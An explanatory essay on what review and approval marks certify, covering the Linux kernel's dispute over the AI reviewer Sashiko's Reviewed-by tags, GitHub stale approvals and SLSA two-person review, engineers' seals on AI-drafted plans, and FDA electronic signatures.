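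Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware monitoring code, replied that no rule barred AI systems from giving the tag. Sashiko had found many real bugs, including in patches that already had Reviewed-by tags, and after several weeks Roeck trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews". Roeck would ignore Kozlowski's objections within that subsystem until there was an official policy.

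In much of this disagreement, Roeck and Kozlowski were arguing about different things, and both could be right. Roeck was defending the accuracy of Sashiko's findings, while Kozlowski's main point was that even an accurate result isn't a person's statement.

Kozlowski's later patch added that tools can't take responsibility for a review, and Ryabitsev (2026), in a reply to Roeck, gave an example of what that responsibility involves. When someone raises a problem with committed code, many of the kernel's tools automatically copy the message to everyone whose Reviewed-by tag is on the commit. If one of those addresses belongs to a bot, nobody at that address can answer.

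Laurent Pinchart conceded that maintainers already give tags very different weights. A maintainer may skip looking at a patch because a particular reviewer has tagged it, while other reviewers' tags may mean nothing. But he thought weak reviews from newcomers were worth accepting because newcomers improve with feedback, and the kernel needs more skilled reviewers. AI reviews arrive in far greater numbers, and the system that writes them doesn't learn from a maintainer's reply.

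This is a good reason to keep people reviewing, but a weaker one to discount what Sashiko finds. Its developers can improve it even if it learns nothing from a particular exchange. Gushchin reported that the percentage of past bugs it detected had risen from the low 30s to the low 50s within a couple of months.

Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers at Intel, raised a problem specific to approvals. A maintainer can check a bug that Sashiko reports by looking at the code, much as a program checks a formal certificate, but can't tell how rigorous the review was when Sashiko reports nothing. A human reviewer builds up a track record, but the model and computing budget behind the name "Sashiko" can change at any time. Nikula also pointed out that parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in every change, and that Reviewed-by is one way to record this. If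 software counted Sashiko's tag as the second person, the requirement would lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

### What Sashiko's test on past bugs measured

Gushchin's main evidence was a test on 1,000 recent bugs. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that identifies the commit that introduced it. Gushchin used these tags to collect the faulty commits, without filtering them, and had Sashiko review them. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs. Gushchin added that human reviewers had missed all of the bugs, and that some, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

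The 100% follows from how Gushchin chose the sample. Only bugs that reached the kernel can get a Fixes tag, so the sample excludes every bug that reviewers caught beforehand. If reviewers had stopped 9,000 of 10,000 bugs and the sample came from the remaining 1,000, they would score zero, just as they would if they had stopped none. The test therefore can't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, or that it would have found the bugs they caught. The announcement also doesn't report how many of the faulty patches had a Reviewed-by tag, so some may have had little review.

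The test supports using Sashiko in addition to human reviewers, since it found about half of a large set of bugs that had got past the existing process. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the announcement omits how Gushchin decided that a comment from Sashiko matched the known bug, and whether the developers had tuned the system on the same 1,000 cases. The sample also excludes bugs that nobody has discovered yet, which may be harder to find.

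The disputed tag meant that Sashiko had found nothing, and the 53% gives a rough idea of how much that lowers the risk of a bug. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patches contain a bug that human reviewers missed. If Sashiko catches 53 of them and passes everything else, 47 of the 947 patches it passes are faulty, or about 5%. A clean result would then cut the risk from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but falls well short of showing that a patch has no bugs.

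The test contains no sound patches, so it can't measure false positives. A system that objected to every line of every patch might score very well. Gushchin acknowledged that false positives are much harder to measure, and asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to test on. Gushchin manually checked some of the reviews and judged that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised trivial points.

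The maintainers disagreed about how many of its reports were correct. Kozlowski thought roughly 80–90% were false positives, while Roeck thought roughly 80–90% were true positives. Neither published a count. They may have been seeing different material, since Kozlowski works on other parts of the kernel and Gushchin had said that only some subsystems had good prompts. Danilo Krummrich, another maintainer, found the feedback decent for C code but weaker for Rust, especially where the two languages meet.

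They may also have meant different things by "false". Developers of the ext4 file system found that some reports described real flaws that the patch hadn't introduced, and others described flaws that didn't matter. For example, Sashiko warned that two processes reading a file at once could disrupt the code that predicts which data to load next. That was true, but a wrong prediction there does little harm. A maintainer could reasonably count this as a correct report or as noise. Tso (2026) said in a mailing list reply that, after a trial, the ext4 developers found the false-positive rate low enough to ask for Sashiko's reviews to go to their whole list.

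These percentages are shares of Sashiko's reports, so they mostly indicate how much of a maintainer's time it wastes and are less informative about its clean results. In the example above, false alarms would reduce the number of patches that pass, but if they were equally common for sound and faulty patches, about 5% of the patches that pass would still be faulty.

### A person with known identity

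Gushchin paused the tags the day Kozlowski complained. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suggested that Sashiko report a clean result as an ordinary sentence with a link, which the kernel's tools wouldn't parse as a tag. Gushchin agreed.

In the same thread, Corbet (2026) confirmed writing the reviewer's statement with human reviewers in mind, but admitted that it took no position on AI because automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar". Corbet suggested a separate "Scanned-by" tag. Theodore Tso objected that such a tag wouldn't show what the scan had found, and preferred a link to the review. Mauro Carvalho Chehab pointed out that two runs of the same model can give different results for the same code. Kozlowski saw no reason to record AI scans, since the kernel's history doesn't record clean results from its other checking tools.

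Kozlowski then proposed a documentation change, *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*. The old text allowed any interested reviewer "who has done the work" to offer a Reviewed-by tag. The new text adds that the reviewer must be "a person with known identity". Corbet applied the change to the documentation tree on 25 May 2026, nine days after the first complaint.

Someone who replied to the first version of the patch supported the restriction, arguing that the tag is for people, whether or not they use a tool. The same person said that a reviewer does more than look for bugs, and must also agree with the larger design and with making the change at all. A reviewer may therefore read Sashiko's report, form their own view and give the tag. They may not simply pass on Sashiko's verdict under their own name, because the rule still requires them to have done the review themselves, though nobody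 could tell from the tag whether they had.

The patch was a test of Kozlowski's 2020 rule about carrying tags over. The first version had received five approvals, two of them Reviewed-by tags. Kozlowski then added "with known identity" at developer David Hildenbrand's suggestion and kept all five on the second version, explaining that the change seemed to be in the spirit of the first and that nobody had objected. A digest comparison would have invalidated all five. Keeping them was convenient and probably harmless, but the added words did change the rule. A reviewer could support barring bots but oppose barring people who review under a pseudonym.

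### Disclosing AI help with Assisted-by

The kernel has a separate tag for AI help in writing a patch. At a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI tools. The resulting document in the Linux kernel documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*, gives guidance to both developers and AI tools. Levin's patch *Add AI Coding Assistants documentation* also added an instruction to the kernel's introductory file for AI coding assistants to follow the policy.

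It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy on AI-written code shipped with Linux 7.0. An AI agent may not add a Signed-off-by tag. The person submitting the patch has to review everything the AI produced, confirm that it meets the licensing requirements, and sign off in their own name. Signed-off-by therefore carries a duty to review AI-written code, but the certificate the signer accepts still covers only origin and licensing.

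The patch should also carry an Assisted-by tag that names the AI tool and the model version, for example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". By July 2026 several developers wanted to change this. Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model advertised AI companies for free and gave readers almost no information. Layton's patch *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* would have dropped the requirement, because not everyone complied and it wasn't clear what the information was for.

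Others wanted developers to state in the tag how they had used the AI. In a reply to Layton, Pinchart suggested adding a comment such as "generate some test cases". Ryabitsev had already tried a version that listed design, code generation and tests. Either would be more useful to a reviewer than the model's name, because code that an AI system designed needs different scrutiny from code that a person designed and an AI system tested. The model's name matters more for an AI review because, as Nikula had argued, the review's quality depends on what was running that day.

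In a July exchange with Brauner and Layton, Corbet was willing to apply the shorter tag if there was truly a consensus. Corbet had put Brauner's change on a branch but was still nervous about adopting it, and asked the kernel's Technical Advisory Board whether it agreed (Corbet, 2026, *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 22 July). Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting Assisted-by tags before applying patches. At that point the written rule still asked for the tool and model version, and its enforcement depended on which maintainer handled the patch.

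### Stale approvals on hosted repositories

Most software teams use a hosting service such as GitHub instead of emailing patches. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague clicks a button to approve it. The service stores the approval in its own database, not in the Git history. It can therefore enforce rules about approvals automatically, but a project that moves elsewhere with only its Git history loses the approvals.

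By default, GitHub keeps counting an approval after the developer pushes (uploads) more changes. This creates a stale approval, which was given to one version of a work but is still displayed on a later one. On GitHub, the colleague who edited the refund program on Tuesday could merge the change using Adler's stale approval.

Administrators can set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals. GitHub then records the diff (the added and removed lines) at the time of approval. If the diff changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. The page's timeline shows the dismissal, and the old approval stays on record. This requires no digital signature from Adler, but it depends on GitHub and on administrators who could switch the setting off.

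Another setting requires someone other than the person who pushed last to approve the latest changes. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but a colleague with access could push extra code to Adler's pull request and then approve it, since Adler is still its author. With this setting, the colleague's approval isn't enough.

GitHub's documentation presents this as a compromise for large changes that need many reviews, because it leaves earlier approvals in place. Suppose a project requires two approvals, and Adler and another reviewer both approve on Monday. After Tuesday's push, only the other reviewer reapproves. GitHub still counts two approvals, but only one reviewer has seen the final code.

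### Rebases and merges

While a pull request waits for review, other developers keep changing the main version of the program. The pull request's author can catch up by rebasing, which means reapplying the same edits on top of the newer version. Rebasing gives each commit a new digest, because the digest covers the previous commit as well as the files. A system that tied Adler's approval to a commit's digest would therefore cancel the approval after every rebase, even if the added and removed lines were exactly the same.

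Comparing the edits themselves avoids this. Git can compute a "patch ID", a digest of the diff that ignores line numbers, so the ID usually stays the same after a rebase that needed no manual corrections. Gerrit, another code review system, lets a project keep approvals after such a "trivial" rebase and drop them after any other change to the code.

But the same edit can behave differently when other code changes. Suppose the refund program calls a function that counts the days since a purchase, and Adler approves an edit that allows refunds when the count is at most 30. Another developer then changes the function to count only working days. The two edits are in different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. The lines Adler approved are unchanged, but customers can now return goods for six weeks instead of 30 days.

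A diff comparison would not detect the problem. A digest of the whole program would detect the change, but it would also invalidate Adler's approval whenever anyone edited an unrelated file. If the team had a formal certificate, it could check the combined program again and find that the old proof no longer worked. Teams without one rely on tests. GitHub's merge queue combines each approved change with the latest version of the program and the changes ahead of it in the queue, then runs the tests before merging. If the shop has a test for a purchase made 35 days earlier, the queue will catch the mistake. No reviewer looks at the combined result unless a test fails.

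### Two-person review in the SLSA source track

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for protecting software against tampering. Version 1.2 added a source track, which grades how well a project controls changes to its code. The first level requires version control. The second requires the project to preserve its history and record how each revision came about, and the third requires it to enforce its stated technical controls continuously. The fourth adds review by a second person.

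At that level, two trusted people have to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the program. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The approval has to cover the final revision, so any later edit needs approval too. An approval normally applies to only one branch of one repository, and moving reviewed code to another branch generally requires a new review. This restriction addresses part of the refund problem, since code that is safe on one branch may not be safe on another.

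Keeping a tag through minor changes, as the kernel does, wouldn't satisfy the final-revision rule by itself. The maintainer who applies the last version might count as the second person, although the tags don't distinguish that role from passing the patch along.

SLSA sets no standard for how carefully the second person must read a change. It recommends that reviews at least cover security, and requires the hosting system to show reviewers clearly what they are approving. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no single person can control its code and identity. An AI coding agent that follows one developer's instructions would fit that exemption poorly, because the developer could use it to make changes that nobody else had agreed to.

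GitHub applied a similar principle to its own AI tools, according to its 2025 documentation. Its AI reviewer left comments but never approvals, so it couldn't count toward a required number of reviewers. A developer who asked GitHub's coding agent to write a pull request couldn't supply the required approval for it. Otherwise one person could have requested, approved and merged the code, with the agent counted as the second party.

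### Signed reviews and signed commits

Morrison's proposed Reviewed-By trailer, described earlier, would add cryptographic signatures to this kind of approval. It would also use software to bar AI reviewers. Every signer has a registered identity in one of three classes, and a program checking a review must reject it if the identity belongs to a bot or an AI model. A reviewer who used AI to draft the review should disclose this on a separate line.

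Since May 2026 the kernel has let only people with known identities sign. Morrison's proposal also allows organisations, and treats pseudonymous reviewers as equal to named ones because some fields rely on anonymous peer review. Software can enforce Morrison's classes only as far as people register honestly, and a person who lets an AI system use their private key would pass every check.

In the kernel, Reviewed-by is always an approval, but in Morrison's format a Reviewed-By line can accompany a verdict of "reject". A tool that only counted such lines would therefore count rejections as approvals. Git's traditional digests use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same digest, and Morrison advises against accepting SHA-1 digests for high-stakes reviews. The May 2026 draft was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

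Signed commits are already common, but they don't certify review. A developer can sign a commit with a private key, and GitHub marks it "Verified" if the signature is valid. In 2026 GitHub began signing its coding agent's commits. Before that, projects that required signed commits couldn't merge the agent's work until someone rewrote the commits. If that person signed the new commits, the history could show a human's verified signature on code that the AI system had written.

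The agent's own signature records more accurately where the code came from. But people can easily misread "Verified" next to a commit as a judgment about the code. If GitHub's agent had made the 90-day edit to the refund program, its commit could carry a valid signature and the "Verified" mark before anyone had read it.

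## The professional engineer's seal

Each US state licenses its own professional engineers and requires them to put a seal and signature on certain plans, specifications and reports. An engineer who carelessly seals a set of drawings can lose their licence, while a Linux developer who gives a careless Reviewed-by tag risks their reputation. The seal is typically a round mark up to two inches across, with the engineer's name and licence number. Engineers used to apply it with a rubber stamp or an embossing press, and now often paste it into a file as an image. They call this "sealing" the document, but the mark by itself neither detects nor prevents later edits.

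### What the engineer vouches for

An engineer who seals a document takes professional responsibility for the work, according to the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*. The seal also indicates that, to the best of the engineer's knowledge and ability, the document is accurate, complies with the codes in force when they submit it, and follows customary standards of practice. The department notes that its guidelines are not themselves law.

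The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, describes the seal in *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023) as a legal representation that the engineer had "responsible charge" of the work and a certification that the work was competent and met the standard of care. That standard is the care and skill that engineers ordinarily use in similar circumstances at the same time and place.

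Suppose Helen Marsh, a licensed engineer, seals plans for a retaining wall behind a house, and the wall later collapses. Her seal certified something untrue if she skipped a soil test that any competent engineer would have ordered, but it may not have if the ground had a defect that no competent engineer would have looked for. Like a kernel reviewer, Marsh doesn't promise a perfect result, but she is responsible for the design as well as her review of it.

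Engineers can limit what a seal covers. *Seals* (1982, last amended 2015), a chapter of the rules of the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, requires a note under each seal when two engineers seal the same sheet. Each note names the subject that engineer is responsible for. In New York, an engineer who reviewed only some aspects of a design should say so on the document. Clients ask engineers to sign certifications that someone else has worded. An Alabama engineer has to narrow the wording or refuse to sign if it goes beyond the engineer's competence, services or supervision, and can face discipline for signing it unchanged.

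### Responsible charge and finished drawings

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), made up of 69 licensing boards, drafts a Model Law and Model Rules that states can adopt. In NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), a committee proposed defining a seal as a mark representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". The Model Law, as quoted by the National Society of Professional Engineers, currently defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work".

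NSPE considers an engineer to be in responsible charge only if they are active in the work from conception to completion and make the engineering decisions personally or through people they direct. Someone who only reviews the drawings afterwards does not qualify.

Suppose Marsh receives a stranger's plans for the retaining wall, checks every dimension, recalculates the loads and finds no mistakes. Under NSPE's definition, she still can't claim responsible charge, though she could if she had directed a junior colleague who produced exactly the same plans. A proof checker checks a program regardless of who wrote it or how, but a seal attests to the history of the work, which nobody can confirm by inspecting the drawings.

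The plans show how deep the footing is, but not which soil reports the designer read or which alternatives they rejected. An engineer who took part in those decisions knows where the weak assumptions are, but may be slower to question the ones they helped choose. In Sion and April's software experiment, AI verifiers working in a fresh context caught more faults than the AI system that had built the programs. That is weak evidence about human engineers, but it suggests that the strict rule does more to ensure that a qualified person made the decisions than to find the most errors.

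Alabama's rules are looser in one respect. There, a seal can also mean that the engineer reviewed another licensed engineer's or surveyor's document "in sufficient depth to fully coordinate and assume responsibility" for it. However, the same chapter elsewhere allows a seal only on work that was under the sealer's responsible charge, which requires four documented conditions:

1. The client made the request directly to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
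2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and had input before they were complete.
3. The engineer reviewed the final documents.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

These passages are hard to reconcile, since a review of finished drawings can't meet the second condition. Another provision suggests how thorough the review has to be. An engineer who takes over from an unavailable colleague, or adapts a standard or out-of-state design, has to redo all the professional services, including calculations and building code research, but doesn't have to repeat tasks such as drafting.

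Utah and New York more clearly allow review after the fact. Under the Utah statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, an engineer may seal plans by another licensed engineer, an architect or a person legally exempt from licensing, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. In New York, a rule published by the New York State Education Department makes it misconduct for engineers to seal work they have neither done nor thoroughly reviewed. An engineer who seals someone else's work must also write a thorough evaluation and keep it for at least six years. The department's examples include plans that an owner or the owner's unlicensed employee drew for the owner's project. An engineer who seals such plans may take on as much responsibility as if they had drawn them.

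### Sealing a design that an AI system drafted

An AI system can't hold an engineering licence, because the Model Law grants licences to individuals who have the required education and experience, pass examinations and supply five references. How much this matters depends on whether Marsh used the system herself or received its finished work. Most of these rules predate AI drafting, so the entries below interpret their wording and are not settled law.

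| Standard | Marsh directs the AI system from the start | A homeowner brings Marsh finished AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE's definition | She can seal the plans if she makes the engineering decisions. | She can't seal them. |
| Alabama | She can seal them if she meets and documents all four conditions. | She can't rely on review alone, because that provision covers only licensed people's work. |
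| Utah | The plans probably count as her own work. | It is unclear whether the homeowner "prepared" the plans and is exempt from licensing. |
| New York | The plans probably count as her own work. | She may be able to seal them after a thorough review and a written evaluation. |

Under Alabama's distinction, Marsh might be able to seal a mediocre engineer's plans after an in-depth review, but not better plans from an AI system after the same review. The distinction seems less arbitrary if a licence is partly a way of holding someone to account. A licensed author can explain their choices and face discipline for bad ones, and greater accuracy doesn't enable an AI system to do either. Kozlowski objected to Sashiko's tags on similar grounds. In Alabama, Marsh's safest course would be to treat the homeowner's plans as a sketch of what the client wants and start her own design, which would use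 up much of the time the AI system had saved.

### Voiding the seal or adding a second one

Suppose Marsh signs and seals the wall plans digitally, and a contractor then edits the file to reduce the steel bars from 16 millimetres to 12.

The Pennsylvania Code's *Digital signature and seal* (2022) requires a digital seal to be unique to the engineer, verifiable, under the engineer's sole control, and linked to the document so that changing any data invalidates the seal. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for Digitally Signing and Sealing Electronically Transmitted Plans* (2025) sets the same four conditions for digital signatures and also requires a certification authority to confirm the engineer's identity. In Florida, a change invalidates the document as well as the signature. The contractor's edit, or even the correction of a misspelt street name, would therefore leave the plans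 without a valid seal in either state. The failed check wouldn't by itself show who made the change or what it was.

New York's law focuses on who made the change. Section 7209 of its Education Law requires every sealed document to carry a warning that nobody may alter it except under the direction of a licensed engineer or surveyor. An engineer who alters it must add their own seal, the words "altered by", their signature, the date and a specific description of the alteration. Alabama also requires a description and date for every revision. A different engineer who makes a revision must add their own seal, and nobody may remove the original.

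If a second engineer had approved the thinner bars in New York, the plans would carry Marsh's seal followed by the second engineer's, with a note such as "bars on sheet 3 reduced from 16 mm to 12 mm". After a collapse, an investigator could see which engineer was responsible for each decision. In Pennsylvania or Florida, the edit would instead cancel the existing approval, much as GitHub can dismiss an approval when the code changes.

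The chain depends on people declaring their edits. A contractor who changed the number and said nothing would be breaking New York law, but Marsh's stamp would look the same. A digital signature would expose the edit to anyone who checked the signature. A firm can use both approaches by keeping Marsh's signed file untouched and issuing the altered plans as a new file with the second engineer's seal, note and digital signature.

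Even with a complete chain, the New York guideline doesn't settle who is responsible for the bars and footing together. The second engineer's note covers the bars and Marsh's original seal covers the footing, but she may have designed the footing assuming thicker bars. NSPE recommends consulting the original engineer before changing anything. It also advises an engineer who takes over a project to review all the calculations and be able to endorse the whole design.

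Paper copies cause another problem. Pennsylvania treats a printout with the image of the signature and seal as confirmation that nobody altered the file after signing, even though the contractor could edit the file, ignore the software's warning and print it with Marsh's seal still showing. The alteration legally voids the seal, but the people building the wall can't tell from the paper that the file was altered. Florida instead requires the text "Signature must be verified on any electronic copies" beside the seal.

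### The ethics case on AI drafting

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. These opinions are not legal rulings. The board addressed AI drafting in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the society's magazine ran in 2025.

"Engineer A" was an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had always checked A's reports but had recently retired. A client wanted a report on a contaminant, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site that Engineer A had monitored for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A used AI software to draft both and didn't tell the client about the AI. Engineer A had not used the drafting tool before.

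Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for text that matched its wording. A made small changes, marked the report as a draft, sealed it and sent it. A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for site conditions. The client thought the report was satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. In the plans, the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

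The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. A was competent and had verified the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations.
2. Using AI for the design was not unethical in itself. A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the work.
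3. A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, although engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The third conclusion fits poorly with the board's discussion, which argued that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's section on giving credit. An engineer could therefore cite the opinion for or against disclosure.

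The board also quoted NSPE's strict definition of responsible charge, but its findings depended more on how well A had reviewed the drafts than on when A got involved. For both documents, A gathered the information, gave it to the software and checked what came back. The board accepted that the report was under A's direction and control because A had checked it thoroughly, and faulted the plans because A hadn't. This is closer to New York's approach than to NSPE's definition. The board was stricter in its advice on using AI, saying that engineers should treat it like an intern, set guidelines and constraints for the solution, and then challenge the result.

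The client's complaints were strong evidence that A hadn't reviewed the plans thoroughly enough. If the software had happened to produce correct plans, the review would have been just as cursory and the seal just as improper, but the client would have had little reason to suspect it.

The board has long accepted new tools. In Case 90-6, it decided that engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided drafting systems, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. In Case 98-3, it objected when an engineer with no experience in facilities design began offering that service using a CD-ROM. The CD-ROM's advertisement had promised that even someone who had never designed a highway could do so by pointing and clicking. Engineer A, by contrast, had the relevant expertise, but the board complained that A hadn't used it on the plans.

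### Official guidance on AI and its legal force

NCEES adopted position statement 6.10, on the responsible use of AI, in 2025. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must not use AI to work outside their competence. They must check AI outputs independently before using them, and should document the methods, data sources and assumptions so others can verify the results. NCEES also urges licensing boards to write specific guidelines or rules.

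The statement doesn't bind engineers unless a state adopts it. In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to the state's licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a letter explaining that it was not part of Idaho law or rule. The board shared the statement anyway because it had seen a noticeable increase nationally in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

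The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors went further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which it approved on 16 July 2025. The guidelines require an engineer who uses AI to keep direct control of the work, oversee all input data, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The engineer should also keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs, to demonstrate responsible charge. These records supply some of the history that finished drawings lack, but the engineer writes and stores them, so an outsider has to trust that nobody edited them later.

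The requirement to be able to reproduce the output is demanding and somewhat unclear. If Marsh asks an AI system for the loads on the retaining wall, she can repeat the calculation with ordinary software. If she asks it to arrange a drainage network, she could design a working network, but probably not the same one. The board may mean only that she must be able to do the job herself. A formal certificate doesn't require this, since whoever runs the checker doesn't need to be able to write the proof.

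The guidelines interpret binding rules and are not rules themselves. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *21 NCAC 56 .0701* (2023) forbids engineers from sealing any plan unless they were in responsible charge "through direct control and personal supervision". Another rule, *21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101* (1976), makes it misconduct to seal "work done by another individual" without responsible charge. An AI system is probably not an "individual", but the first rule applies no matter who or what drafted the plan. An engineer who ignored the guidelines would therefore face discipline under the rules, and without the recommended records would have trouble proving responsible charge.

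Other boards disagree about whether AI requires new rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like other software, with output that engineers should review for completeness and accuracy. The board concluded that its existing rules were adequate. In October 2025 Zana Raybon, executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, wrote that AI, remote work and other digital changes were altering engineering in ways that Florida's regulatory framework "wasn't built to handle".

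### Stolen seals

All these rules assume that the engineer named on the seal applied it. An undated bulletin from the Maryland Board for Professional Engineers, *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers*, describes a significant increase in misuse, which used to be infrequent and local. More recently, the board has received complaints about design work bought through freelance websites, including Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, investigators traced the use of three engineers' seals to someone in Bangladesh. In another, a person posing as a professional engineer turned out to live in Ukraine.

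*Protect the Public & Be Aware*, from Oregon's licensing board (OSBEELS), explains how such a fraud usually comes to light. A customer hires a supposed engineer online, often for a fraction of the normal price, and submits the stamped plans for a building permit. An official notices a mistake, such as a wrong expiry date on the stamp, and contacts the engineer named on the stamp, who has never heard of the project. By then the seller has usually deleted their account, and the customer has plans they can't use.

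A forger who copied the date correctly and drew competent plans might never prompt that call, so complaints probably understate the problem. They also don't measure how common it is, and neither board gives a count. NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on fraudulent seals, and its chief executive called such seals a "growing issue" in *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the council's newsletter.

Gonzalez (2026), who chairs Florida's board, writes that engineers whose seals are forged are typically not legally responsible for the work if they neither authorised the use of the seal nor had any involvement. This is fair to the engineers, but it leaves a customer who relied on the seal with nobody to hold responsible except the forger, who may be abroad. Gonzalez advises engineers to lock up physical seals, avoid sharing editable sealed files and search online for unauthorised uses of their name.

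The Maryland board recommends digital signatures, which are much harder to forge than a picture of a stamp. But a forger can paste in an image of the seal without a digital signature, and an official who doesn't expect one won't notice that it's missing. New York doesn't require engineers to sign electronically or local authorities to accept electronic signatures, so a missing signature there isn't suspicious in itself.

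Checking a digital signature would not catch every misuse of a seal. Huett's *Engineering Forgeries* describes an engineer's child who kept using the parent's seal and signature after the parent died, and an unlicensed person who used the seal of the engineer they worked for. If either had also obtained the engineer's private key and password, the digital signature would have verified until someone revoked the credentials. The Maryland board therefore also recommends contacting every engineer named on a project to confirm that they took part.

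## Signed records in medicine and drug manufacture

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires each signed electronic record to state what the signature means, because one employee in a drug factory may sign a record to show that she wrote it and another to show that he checked it, and their signatures look alike. An engineer's seal doesn't need this explanation because state law fixes its meaning.

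The requirement is in Part 11 of the agency's regulations, which the government's online edition reproduces as eCFR's *Part 11* (1997). It applies to the electronic records that FDA regulations require companies to keep, including those of drug and device makers. A signed record must show three things:

1. The signer's printed name.
2. The date and time of signing.
3. The meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship".

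All three must appear on screen and in printouts, and the company must protect them with the same controls as the rest of the record. In Morrison's proposed format for signed reviews, the verdict has no such protection.

An electronic signature under Part 11 can be any symbol that a person adopts as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature, and need not be a digital signature. On a "closed system", where the people responsible for the records also control access, a user name and password are enough. On an open system, the company must add measures such as encryption or digital signatures where circumstances require them. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out or copy it to another record "by ordinary means". In a closed system, the seal therefore depends largely on access controls and the people who administer them.

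Part 11 is stricter about identity than most of the schemes described so far. The company must verify each person's identity before issuing a signature, and may never reassign that signature to someone else. It must also run the system so that using another person's signature would take at least two people working together.

### One batch record under four labels

Suppose a factory is making blood-pressure tablets. The instructions for batch 118 call for 20 minutes of mixing, but the batch record lists 26. An AI system has drafted a paragraph concluding that the extra six minutes did no harm. The paragraph ends with "Dana Okafor, 3 November 2026, 14:20", followed by a label. It later turns out that the mixer ran for 36 minutes.

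Part 11 gives the four labels as examples without defining them, so a company has to define them in its own procedures. The table uses their ordinary meanings.

| Label | What Okafor is claiming | What the 36 minutes suggest about her |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | She wrote this account. | She wrote down the wrong time or accepted it from somewhere else. |
| Review | She checked the account against evidence such as the mixer's printout. | She missed the discrepancy or never looked at the printout. |
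| Approval | She accepts the conclusion, and the batch may move to the next step. | She let the batch through on a wrong figure, perhaps because she trusted a reviewer. |
| Responsibility | She answers for the mixing step, whoever carried it out. | She has to account for the error, even if a colleague made it. |

The label "Review" alone doesn't show whether Okafor agreed with the conclusion. She could have decided that the paragraph was wrong and signed only to record that she had checked it. None of the labels shows what she compared with what. Part 11 requires the signed record to include the meaning of the signature but not the scope of the review, so a reader who wants to know whether she looked at the printout has to find the company's procedure and assume that she followed it.

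"Authorship" fits badly here because the AI system wrote the paragraph. Kornai's objection to calling a lightly corrected AI draft one's own work would apply to Okafor too. But the list in Part 11 is open, so a company could add a label such as "AI draft, checked against the mixer printout". That would be more accurate than the four listed labels and would give the reader part of a scope statement.

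### Correcting the record without hiding the mistake

On Wednesday morning a supervisor, Lena Stein, notices the error and changes 26 to 36. Part 11 requires the system to keep an audit trail, a computer-generated, time-stamped log of the entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure previously recorded information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Anyone investigating the batch can therefore still see that the original entry was 26.

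Part 11 doesn't require Stein to give a reason, and it doesn't specify what happens to Okafor's signature when someone changes the text above it. A proposed revision of *Annex 11*, the part of the European Union's manufacturing rules that covers computerised systems, addresses both points. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, issued the draft for consultation in July 2025.

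Under the draft, the audit trail must record who made a change, the old and new values, and when it happened, and the system must ask the user why. The entry for batch 118 might read "L. Stein, production supervisor, 4 November 2026, 09:12, mixing time changed from 26 to 36 minutes, figure misread from printout". No user should be able to edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing may switch it off, and doing so should create an entry.

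The draft lets companies either prevent anyone from modifying a signed record, such as Okafor's, or allow changes and make the altered record "clearly appear as unsigned". These are the two senses of "sealed". The second option would prevent a stale approval, as GitHub's dismissal setting does. Okafor would have to look at the 36 minutes and decide whether to sign again.

Some factories keep the record on a computer but still print a signature page and sign it in ink. The draft suggests printing a digest of the electronic record on that page, which would tie Okafor's ink signature to the version that says 26.

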